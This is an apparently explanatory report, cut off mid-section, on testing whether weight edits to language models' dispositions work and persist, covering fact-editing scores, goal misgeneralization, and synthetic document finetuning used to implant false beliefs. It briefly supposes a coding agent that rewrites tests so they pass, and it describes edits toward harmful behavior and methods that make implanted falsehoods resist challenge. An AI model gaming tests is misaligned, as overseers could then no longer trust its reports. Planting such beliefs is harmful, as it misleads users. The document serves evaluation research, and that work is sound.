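# How to test whether a change to a language model's dispositions worked and lasted

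## What is a disposition edit, and how are edits to facts scored?

A disposition edit is a lasting change to a language model's weights, intended to change how the model tends to behave. For example, a developer might want a model to admit its mistakes more readily or give shorter answers in every conversation, without having to ask each time. Research on editing models started with much narrower changes to single facts, such as which city a tower stands in. Researchers settled on a handful of scores for those edits, and the same scores are the obvious choice for testing disposition edits.

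### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model takes text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and calculating again. The calculation passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part that moves information between positions in the text and a feed-forward part that transforms the result at each position separately. Both parts use large tables of fixed numbers called weights. GPT-J, which is used in many editing experiments, has about 6 billion of them. Training sets the weights by making small adjustments, over enormous amounts of text, that make the actual next token more probable.

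Activations are the numbers that the layers produce while processing a text. They differ from prompt to prompt and last only until the calculation ends, whereas the weights stay the same until somebody changes them. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

Editing a model means changing its weights so that it behaves differently on some inputs and as before on the rest. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "knowledge editing" more broadly, to include methods that leave the weights alone and supply the new information from outside, for instance in the prompt. An instruction such as "answer briefly" works that way. It changes the model's activations but not its weights, so the long answers come back once someone deletes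 it.

### Editing a single fact

Fact editing breaks a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In an example from *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023), the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is "is in" and the object is Paris. The edit changes only the object, so that the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that most later work builds on. They first looked for which part of the network matters most when the model produces a fact. They ran prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the subject's name so that "Seattle" became less likely, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones made "Seattle" more likely again. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL,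 a model with 1.5 billion weights, the middle layers stood out at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring the feed-forward parts there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for the attention parts.

ROME then treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a layer as a lookup table. The subject's name produces a vector $k_*$, the key, and multiplying $W$ by the key gives another vector, the value, which carries what the model will go on to write about that subject. A search finds a value $v_*$ that makes the new object probable. The last step changes $W$ so that the old key fetches the new value:

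$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. The update uses the matrix $C$, which summarizes the keys that Wikipedia text produces, to limit the disturbance to other stored associations.

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to MEMIT, which solves for many keys and values together and spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). MEMIT inserted up to 10,000 facts at once. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added a safeguard for everything that should stay the same. It gathers the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$ and projects the weight change $\Delta$ with a matrix $P$ chosen so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, up to a small numerical tolerance.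 Since $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$, the layer returns the same values for those keys as before, however large the change is.

### The three standard scores

The usual scores also come from the ROME paper. Earlier tests often used new answers to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability, which made editing look easier than it is. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each replacing a true fact with a false one that starts out improbable. Each record has a prompt for the edit, two rewordings of that prompt, and ten prompts about neighboring subjects for which the old answer is true. If the edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a neighboring prompt might be about the location of the Louvre, which the model should still place in Paris.

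They also used zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), an older question-answering set that pairs each fact with a paraphrase and one unrelated fact. Here $o^*$ is the new answer, $o^c$ is the old one, and $P$ denotes the edited model's probabilities. Each score is the share of prompts that meet a condition, averaged over all edits.

| Score | Condition on CounterFact | Condition on zsRE |
|---|---|---|
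| Efficacy, on the edit prompt $p$ | $P(o^* \mid p) > P(o^c \mid p)$ | $o^* = \arg\max_o P(o \mid p)$ |
| Paraphrase score, on a rewording $p'$ | $P(o^* \mid p') > P(o^c \mid p')$ | $o^* = \arg\max_o P(o \mid p')$ |
| Neighborhood score (also specificity or locality), on a prompt $n$ about another fact | $P(o^c \mid n) > P(o^* \mid n)$ | $o^n = \arg\max_o P(o \mid n)$, with $o^n$ the correct answer to $n$ |

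The CounterFact condition is easier to meet than the zsRE one, which requires the new answer to rank first. CounterFact compares only two answers, so an edit passes if "Rome" has a probability of 2 percent and "Paris" 1 percent, even though the model will nearly always write something else. To make up for this, Meng and colleagues also reported the new answer's average lead on CounterFact. ROME's paraphrase score on GPT-2 XL was 96.4 percent, with an average lead of 62.7 percentage points.

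zsRE's specificity test is weak because its unrelated facts cover a wide range of topics, while an edit is more likely to damage facts close to the one edited. The unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 percent of them correctly, and after each of seven editing methods the figure was between 23.2 and 24.9 percent, even for methods that did obvious harm on CounterFact. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) defines zsRE specificity as the share of unrelated prompts on which the model's top answer is the same as before the edit, so an unedited model would score 100 percent. But the paper's figures for Llama 3 are around 32 percent, and Fang and colleagues report 31.89 percent for the same model before any edit, so the published numbers look like plain accuracy.

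To combine the three scores, researchers take their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{ES} + \frac{1}{PS} + \frac{1}{NS}}$$

Here $ES$, $PS$ and $NS$ stand for the efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores. Suppose a researcher makes 100 edits from CounterFact. The new answer leads on 99 of the 100 edit prompts and on 190 of the 200 rewordings, and the old answer still leads on 750 of the 1,000 neighboring prompts. The scores are 99, 95 and 75 percent, and

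$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{99} + \frac{1}{95} + \frac{1}{75}} \approx 88.3$$

That profile is realistic. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 100, 96.25 and 74.19, or 88.57 overall, for a relative of ROME that made 16 edits at a time.

The ordinary average of 99, 95 and 75 is 89.7, so the choice of mean hardly matters here. It matters much more when one score is very low. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on the new facts, it scored 100 percent on efficacy, 96.6 on paraphrase and 10.3 on neighborhood. The model now gave the new answer for nearly all neighboring subjects too. The ordinary average of these scores is 69, but the harmonic mean is 25.5, barely above the unedited model's 23.6.

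Unedited models also get some neighboring facts wrong, so a neighborhood score of 75 does not mean that the edits broke a quarter of them. GPT-2 XL scores 78.1 before editing and 75.4 after ROME, a loss of under three points. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran AlphaEdit with 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and got 99.25, 93.40 and 68.96, close to the original results. The neighborhood score fell from 89.48 in the unedited model to 68.96, a loss of about 20 points. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the keys in $K_0$, which need not include the neighbors in the test.

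Papers usually also measure the fluency and consistency of the text that the edited model writes. Fluency drops when the text becomes repetitive, and consistency compares the text with reference articles about the new answer. Consistency may be the less reliable measure. Suresh and Hariharan got a consistency score of 3.44 where the original paper reports 32.40, and could not find out why.

### Dispositions and goals

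A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in the many different situations that call for it. Papers also call it a propensity or a trait. An honest model, for example, would report that its own code failed a test, and would tell a user that a source they asked for does not exist. These two situations have no subject, relation or wording in common.

A goal is an outcome that a system works toward by different means and in different settings. A coding agent whose goal is to make the tests pass, for example, will repair the program if it can, and may rewrite the tests if it can't. A disposition such as brevity need not involve a goal, because the short answers may not serve any further outcome. A few examples of behavior may not show whether a disposition has a goal behind it, but a system with a goal will tend to try other means when someone blocks the usual ones.

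An edited fact has one right continuation for a given prompt, and an experimenter can write it down in advance. Fact scores look for that one expected answer, and they work badly for a disposition such as caution, in large part because many different replies can be acceptable. A cautious model should ask before it deletes a folder but not before it spells a word, and it could phrase either reply in many ways.

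A disposition also differs from a capability, which is what a model can do when it tries. A model may be able to write a very persuasive lie and almost never write one. The two interact, since no amount of honesty lets a model confess to an error that it cannot detect. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turned the difference into a formal one. For a capability, the standard statistical model is a single rising curve, on which more ability means a better chance of success at any task. For a propensity, they give each task an interval from $b_l$ to $b_u$ and let success depend on whether the model's level $\theta$ falls inside it. In its basic form the probability of success is a product of two logistic curves (S-shaped curves that run between 0 and 1), one rising around $b_l$ and one falling around $b_u$:

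$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\cdot\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $a$ sets how steep the curves are. Their example is a system with a bias toward red or blue objects that has to choose the pot with more money in it. A strong bias in either direction costs it money. An edit to a disposition can therefore overshoot, so making a language model more cautious does not always make it better. The mathematical model also doesn't specify which dispositions are good. This line of work leaves that open deliberately, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) recommends "propensity" as a less loaded word than "alignment".

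### How researchers change a disposition

Five methods come up again and again, often in combination.

- A calculated weight edit uses a formula to work out the change to a weight matrix, as ROME does for a fact. A researcher could collect the keys that requests for medical advice produce and solve for a change that makes them fetch the values typical of a cautious reply.
- A steering direction is a direction in the space of activations along which a behavior becomes stronger or weaker, and a researcher can build it into the weights so that it acts on every prompt. One might subtract the average activations of flattering replies from those of frank replies and add the difference permanently to a middle layer.
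- Fine-tuning on demonstrations trains the model to imitate examples of the wanted behavior, for instance a few thousand conversations in which an assistant admits that it is unsure.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers, scores them and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A reward that drops as answers get longer will produce a briefer model.
- Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on generated documents written as if a claim or value were already true of the world or of the model. The documents might be news stories and manuals that mention in passing that this model always reports its own errors.

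With a calculated edit or a built-in direction, the researcher knows exactly which weights changed and by how much. With the three training methods, the researcher chooses the examples or the reward, but training spreads the change over a great many weights, and the researcher still has to find out what the model learned. This report counts all five as disposition edits because each changes the model's weights in a way that is meant to make it act differently.

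### Did it work, did it reach the right situations, did it last?

An edit worked if, in the situations it was meant for, the edited model behaves differently from the unedited one, in the intended direction and by a sensible amount. The comparison with the unedited model is easy to forget, but it matters because that model may already show some of the intended behavior. GPT-2 XL rated the false answer above the true one on 22.2 percent of CounterFact's edit prompts before any editing, and a model edited to be more honest may likewise have been fairly honest to begin with.

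An edit can also affect too few situations or too many. A model trained to be brief in conversation may still write rambling code reviews, or it may start leaving the warnings out of its medical answers. The paraphrase and neighborhood scores are crude checks for these two failures. Even for facts they miss a lot, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They sorted the facts around each edit into those that should change with it and those that should stay the same. If a football player moves to a new team, the player's league may have to change, but the player's nationality should not. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, only 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed with the edit did so, and 64.7 percent of those that should have stayed the same changed. A disposition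 has no list of neighboring facts to sort, so somebody first has to decide where it should show and where it should not.

Persistence is how much of an edit's effect on behavior remains after further training. The standard scores don't measure it, because researchers take them before any further training. Developers keep training their models, and each round changes the weights again, including those that carry the edit. Later edits can also damage earlier ones. When Suresh and Hariharan used AlphaEdit to add up to 10,000 facts, performance held steady to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's formula includes a term that protects earlier edits from later ones, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

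## Why do fact-editing scores fail for goals and dispositions?

An edit to a fact can score well on efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood tests even when the model doesn't treat the new fact as true. Researchers found this by slightly changing the test prompts. Edits to goals and dispositions raise further problems, most of which better prompts would not solve.

### High scores can hide failed edits to facts

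Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, checked whether edited models respond to the meaning of a sentence or only to the name in it. They used nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to make 2,000 edits from each of four datasets in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One edit, for example, changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They counted an edit as successful only if the model's output exactly matched the new answer, which is stricter than the usual CounterFact comparison.

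Then they put "not" into the test prompts. A model that had learned an edit changing Danielle Darrieux's mother language to English should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with almost anything except "English". On facts from CounterFact, Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit wrote the edited answer after 95.6 percent of the ordinary prompts and 73.1 percent of the negated ones. On zsRE, the figures were 94.2 and 87.5 percent. They also reversed the test, editing with "is not English" and prompting with "is". On CounterFact, the model still wrote the edited answer 83 percent of the time.

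The editing method probably explains much of this. ROME and similar methods act at the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at that token can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit therefore pushes toward "English" in both cases, and later parts of the network would have to undo the push when "not" follows.

The failure varied by dataset. On Wiki-CounterFact, the same model gave the new answer after only 4.2 percent of negated prompts, but it also did so after only 65.4 percent of ordinary prompts. The main results don't include an unedited model for comparison, so part of the problem may be a general weakness with negation.

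Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. Qwen2.5 edited with AlphaEdit produced the new answer on 86.0 percent of the CounterFact prompts but judged only 31.2 percent of the matching statements correctly, when guessing would give 50 percent. The share of statements judged correctly was lower than the share of prompts that got the new answer in 32 of the 36 combinations of method and dataset. In the other four, fewer than 40 percent of the edits had produced the new answer.

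Earlier text in a conversation can also bring the old answer back. For example, after an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, a mention of the iPhone can make the model answer Apple again. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, built a test set of such cases called CHED. For 21,782 CounterFact facts, they looked up words that a knowledge base links to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. GPT-4o mini then wrote short sentences containing such words to place before the edit prompt. An edit counted as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new answer and not the old one. The table gives the results for 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B.

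| Text before the prompt | Successful edits (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9 |
| A sentence with a word linked to the subject | 82.2 |
| A sentence with a word linked to the old answer | 72.7 |
| A sentence that names the old answer | 46.4 |
| A sentence that names the new answer | 93.6 |

Extra text alone reduces edit success less. In a follow-up that measured only 10 tokens of output, MEMIT succeeded on 92.4 percent of edits after a random sentence and 86.5 percent after one linked to the old answer. Moving the linked sentence into the user's message lowered the success rate to 73.9 percent.

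Park and colleagues partly fixed this with a method that uses distracting sentences while calculating the edit. It raised the 72.7 in the table to 83.1 and the 46.4 to 55.4. Another method, EMMET, reached 78.0 even when the old answer appeared, but it cut the model's average on general tasks from 49.9 to 7.4. A disposition has to hold up in long conversations full of other material, so success on a bare prompt is even weaker evidence for a disposition than for a fact.

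### A disposition has no single correct answer

A cautious reply can take many forms, so an efficacy test would have to pick one cautious sentence and compare its probability with that of one reckless sentence. The result would depend heavily on how the two sentences were phrased, and an edit could make the cautious sentence more probable while the model kept deleting folders without asking.

An early attempt to edit personality ran into this problem. *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PersonalityEdit, a set of 2,000 topics on which GPT-4 wrote opinions that express neuroticism, extraversion or agreeableness. Each edit is meant to make a model show one of these traits when asked for its opinion on one topic, such as the band Coldplay. The edit-success score depends on the probability the edited model assigns to GPT-4's opinions. Mao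 and colleagues also had the edited models write their own opinions, and trained a classifier to identify the trait in each.

The two measures disagreed about which method was better. MEND, in which a trained network turns a single example into a weight change, scored 48.61 on edit success on Llama 2 7B. But the classifier found the intended trait in only 29.82 percent of the edited model's opinions, which is below chance for three traits, even after Mao and colleagues had excluded incoherent opinions. Describing the trait in the prompt, with no change to the weights, scored 35.33 on edit success and 68.50 on the classifier. SERAC had the highest edit success on this model but could not produce fluent text at all. Mao and colleagues concluded that scores based on prewritten text may not be reliable for edits of this kind.

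Sometimes the target is unstable too. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to edit the judgment of nine individual experts into Llama 3.1 8B. The experts had rated business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. For each expert, the researchers used AlphaEdit with a few example ratings and a description of the expert's background. On other proposals, the model's exact matches with the expert's ratings rose from 17.9 to 27.9 percent, and misses by two points or more fell from 54.3 to 41.6 percent. Adding the expert's stated criteria to the edit reduced accuracy for seven of the nine.

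About three months later, the experts rated some of the proposals again. Only 37.5 percent of their ratings stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. That could be just three ratings out of eight, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But if it is roughly right, the experts matched their own earlier ratings less than 40 percent of the time, which makes 27.9 percent look much less like a failure. Exact matching also can't distinguish an edit that missed an expert's way of judging from one that captured it but produced a rating one point off.

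### Rewording a prompt leaves the situation the same

A paraphrase score for an honesty edit might use "Did your code pass the test?" and "Were there any test failures?", which both put the model in the same situation. An honest model should also admit that it couldn't open a file, or that it guessed a figure in a summary, and rewording the question about tests doesn't check either case. To find out whether honesty carries over to other situations, a tester has to change the model's task, who is asking and what the model would gain by lying.

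A small change in wording can also change what the model ought to do. A sensibly cautious model might ask a question when told "Delete the folder" but go ahead when told "Delete the folder, I have a backup." A paraphrase score that treats these similar requests as equivalent, and rewards the same response to both, would favor a model that overlooks the backup.

### A disposition edit should spread, but only so far

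The neighborhood score counts any change outside the edited facts as damage. That makes sense when the edit changes the location of the Eiffel Tower. But if a developer uses coding examples to make a model more honest, the model should become more honest about arithmetic too. If the neighborhood set contains arithmetic mistakes, the score will drop each time the model admits one it used to hide.

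*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) recasts behavior in the form of a fact, with a moral scenario as the subject and an action as the object. For example, a student discussing a group project can share the credit or exaggerate their own part. The paper's benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 scenarios, and its central score is efficacy on the edited scenario. The edit targets the action the model says it would take in 201 scenarios, and a verdict on somebody's action in the other 800. A successful edit in those 800 could leave the model calling lying wrong but lying as much as before.

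The paper's formal objective requires the edited model to give the same output as before on every input outside the edited set. Huang and colleagues then measured accuracy on other moral scenarios, found that a single edit could shift it broadly, and presented the shift as part of what the method can do, for good or ill. Under their own objective, each changed output is an error. The broad shift is the more interesting result for anyone who wants to edit a disposition, but it can't raise an efficacy or neighborhood score.

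Accuracy on moral scenarios also depends on treating a single answer as correct. In one scenario that the benchmark classes as highly ambiguous, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a dying patient who can no longer speak, and the answer key lists refusal as the good action. Capability tests are no substitute, because their scores barely changed after editing. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 62.2 percent of the yes-or-no questions in a standard set before ROME edits toward harmful behavior and 61.8 percent after.

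An edit can also go too far in the situations it was meant for. Suppose a test contains 50 requests to delete important files, and a reply passes if the model asks for confirmation. A model that asks once per request scores 100 percent, and so does one that asks four times and then refuses. The ideal-band model of propensities has an upper limit for this reason, while efficacy only rewards more of the new behavior. A neighborhood set could catch a model that asks permission to spell a word, if the set includes such requests, but it would still miss excessive caution about deleting files.

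### Different goals can produce the same behavior

A system can behave correctly in testing because of a goal that nobody intended. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained small neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

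The agents learned to play well. Then Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had required the same behavior throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. New levels with different obstacles would not have revealed the problem as long as the coin stayed in its usual place, so the agents would have had excellent scores on the equivalents of fact editing's efficacy and paraphrase tests.

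Even with the coin moved, a plain success rate can mislead, because an agent that runs to the end of the level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the small difference.

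More varied training largely solved the problem in this game. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. In the replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

A tester can use the same idea and look for situations in which the possible goals call for different actions. For example, if one of the tests given to the coding agent is wrong, an agent that aims at working software should report it, while an agent that aims only at passing tests will change the program to fit it. This method can distinguish only between goals that someone has thought of. In CoinRun, the agent could also have been aiming for the right-hand wall, so Langosco and colleagues needed extra experiments to show that "go right" explained its behavior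 better than "go to the wall". In another of their games, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, a preference for color over shape that its performance in training could not have revealed.

### Three models with the same scores

Suppose a developer wants a model to admit its mistakes. They edit three copies of it using chats in which the model's code has failed a test, and they use questions about geography and history as the neighborhood prompts. The first copy admits mistakes only on the edit prompts and others worded much like them. The second becomes honest about its mistakes in chat but not when it works as an agent with files and tools, so the chat format triggers the new behavior. The third becomes honest in both settings.

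| Test (percent) | Unedited model | Memorized the prompts | Changed only in chat | Changed throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 20 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Paraphrase score | 20 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Neighborhood score | 100 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Admits other kinds of mistake in chat | 20 | 20 | 84 | 86 |
| Admits mistakes in reports on agent tasks | 20 | 20 | 22 | 84 |

All three edited models have a harmonic mean of about 94, so that score doesn't distinguish them. Chats about other mistakes, such as a wrong sum or a bad translation, separate the model that memorized the prompts from the other two. Agent tasks separate the model that changed throughout from both the memorizing model and the one that changed only in chat.

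Suppose the developer had included prompts close to the edit in the neighborhood set, as a careful tester of facts would. Of the 100 prompts, 60 are still general questions, and 40 are chats about other mistakes. The memorizing model behaves as before on 98 of them, and its harmonic mean stays at 94. The model that changed throughout now admits 26 mistakes that it used to hide and gets one general question wrong, so it behaves as before on only 73. Its harmonic mean falls to 85, which leaves the memorizing model, the worst edit, with the highest score on this more demanding test.

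Every figure in the table was also measured at a single point in time. Many different sets of weights can produce the same behavior, so two models could match on every row and still respond differently to further training. Efficacy ignores the size of the new answer's lead, which might help predict this difference because a small change to the weights reverses a narrow lead more easily. But a wide lead doesn't guarantee that the change will last, so the developer has to train the model further and measure again.

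### Do portability and ripple-effect tests repair the scores?

Researchers who edit facts already know that the three scores are too narrow, and they have added tests of an edit's consequences. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that an edit that makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp should also make him the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. They called such changes ripple effects and built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with six kinds of test.

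| What the test covers | Example after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is now a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe |
| Other names for the subject | The edit also holds under Prince's full name |
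| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same person |

Zhang and colleagues use "portability" to cover tests of other names, reasoning and logical consequences. ROME's edits to false Wikidata facts in Llama 2 7B scored 98.57 percent on edit success and 55.92 percent on portability. The gap can be much wider. *SUIT* (2025), a paper on a newer editing method, tested AlphaEdit on 100 single edits from RippleEdits. AlphaEdit scored 21 percent on logical consequences and zero on questions that reach the subject through another fact, like the record label question.

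For facts, portability and ripple-effect tests address known weaknesses of the standard approach. They catch many edits that score well on standard tests but don't carry over to related facts. They can do this because the right answers follow logically from the edited fact and other known facts. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling, and if a tower is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, then the tower is in Italy. Cohen and colleagues wrote such rules for each relation and combined them with a knowledge base to work out the right answers.

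Dispositions mostly lack such rules. A model that admits a failed test won't necessarily admit a bad translation. People can be honest at work and lie about their golf scores without contradicting themselves. Whether honesty in one situation comes with honesty in another has to be tested, and the answer may differ from model to model.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes an edit that comes close to changing a disposition. The edit, ConvSent, changes the sentiment a model expresses about a topic such as bananas. They said they didn't measure portability for ConvSent because it concerns a specific topic. None of the eight methods scored above 63 percent on edit success. ROME scored 45.79 percent and got a perfect score for leaving other topics alone, but an edit that did nothing would also get that perfect score.

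A tester can come closer to deriving the consequences of a goal, since an agent with a goal should look for another way to reach it when someone blocks the usual one. But whether it does also depends on what the agent knows, what else it wants and how capable it is. An agent that gives up may lack the goal, or it may not have found another way.

Better ripple scores also tend to depend on knowing the consequences beforehand. In their 2026 study of ripple effects, Huang and colleagues used logical rules to generate the related facts that should change, and gave those facts to every editing method along with the main edit. AlphaEdit then got about 60 percent on logical consequences, compared with the 21 percent that *SUIT* reports for single edits. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the extra facts may not explain the whole gap. For honesty, the equivalent would be to list the situations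 in which a model should be honest and train it on each of them. A good score on that list wouldn't show what the model does in other situations. No rule can generate the missing situations, so somebody has to choose them by judging where honesty matters.

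## How has the depth of an implanted fact been tested, and what carries over?

Tests of implanted facts have gone well beyond ripple effects, and they can be adapted to test dispositions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model treats an implanted fact the way it treats what it learned in its original training. They called the degree to which it does "belief depth" and assessed it by generality (whether the model uses the fact in related tasks), robustness (whether the model maintains the fact when challenged) and internal representation (whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for real knowledge).

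*How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that language models have no crisp beliefs to check, only a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies. If so, an implanted fact is a small set of dispositions, which is some reason to expect the tests for implanted facts to carry over to other dispositions.

### Twenty-four false facts, implanted in three ways

Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility. Nine were egregious, such as the claims that gravity weakens with the cube of distance and that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Five were subtle, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane. Five concerned recent events that the model's training data covered, and five concerned events after that data ended. The researchers presented each fact in a story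 of several paragraphs that gave its background and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too much open, such as whether a year would still have the same length if gravity followed a different law.

They implanted the facts one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods.

- For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each fact, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
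- For AlphaEdit, they split the story into single-sentence claims and turned each one into a subject, a relation and a new object.
- For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and the like, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each generated document began with a tag that the model did not learn to produce. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

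The comparison isn't quite even, because the documents came to about 20 million tokens per fact and AlphaEdit was built for short statements, not stories. But giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently improve its results, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain them.

### Using a fact and defending it

The table shows the seven behavioral tests applied to the cake temperature. The first three measure generality and the last four measure robustness. The open-ended question is the baseline for the three challenges.

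| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe |
| Causal implication | Answer a question about heat safety in commercial bakeries |
| Fermi estimate | Roughly calculate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run |
| Open-ended question | Answer a direct question about baking temperature, under no pressure |
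| Adversarial system prompt | Answer the same question after a notice that it was just finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles |
| Critique | Find what is false in a passage that recommends 450°F |
| Debate | Keep its position for four turns while a second model points out contradictions |

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false story or the true one. The researchers dropped ambiguous answers, which matters most for events that happened after the training data ends. The unedited model declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions about these events, and the document-trained model declined about 20 percent, so the scores cover only the remaining answers. The unedited model also already agreed with many of these false stories. The true events were surprising, and the false stories often said they had not happened.

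AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one piece of the story without the rest. Prompting and document finetuning both did well on the generality tests, though less so on egregious facts. One of the subtle implanted facts was that traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios. In a published example, each model estimated the tuition income of graduate programs that combine psychology and finance. The document-trained model cited the Fibonacci effect and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, and the AlphaEdit model estimated $23.4 million without mentioning it. These are single answers and the gap could be chance, but the judge had to read the reasoning as well as the final number because two models can give nearly the same number when only one of them cites the fact.

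When challenged, prompted models held to the false facts less firmly than document-trained models did. For example, one false fact was that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, when they actually rejected it. After the notice about false finetuning, the prompted model gave the true result, while the document-trained model repeated the invented margin of 52 to 48 percent. Document-trained models also tended to argue back in debates, and longer thinking barely affected them. Qwen3-32B, given up to 1,200 tokens to reason before answering, changed sides partway through in at most 10 percent of cases.

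The exceptions were mostly egregious facts. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to critique a text containing the same law, it identified the law as false. Averaging the two tests would hide this contradiction, which is the most informative result for this edit.

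A fact's prior plausibility, measured by the probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer, explained around 60 percent of the variation in most of the later scores. The method worked best on the model the researchers had used to develop it. Gemma and Qwen 3 sometimes scored about 20 points lower on two of the tests.

### Controls that make the tests more informative

An edited model might only be pretending that a false fact is true. To check, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a fact was true. This model did well on the open-ended questions but much worse when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. They then created situations in which a wrong answer would cause harm. For subtle facts and recent events, the pretending model dropped the false fact far more often than the document-trained model did. The pretending model provides a baseline for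 how high a model can score by pretense alone, and tests of facts edited by other means could use the same baseline.

In one of the challenges, a simulated web search returned the true story, and document-trained models gave up much of their belief in the false one. In a second control, a search that returned the false story moved the unedited model about as far in the opposite direction. The researchers concluded that this challenge measured how much models trust search results and gave little evidence about the depth of the edit.

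The variety of the training documents also affected depth. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models trained only on paraphrases of the story answered direct questions about as well as the others but were much worse at using the fact in indirect tasks, so a paraphrase test would have missed the main benefit of varied documents.

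### Truth probes, standard and adversarial

A model could learn to act as if a fact were true while still representing it as false. Researchers can test for this with a linear probe, which classifies a statement as true if $w \cdot h + b > 0$, where $h$ is a vector of the model's activations, $w$ is a learned set of weights, and $b$ is a constant.

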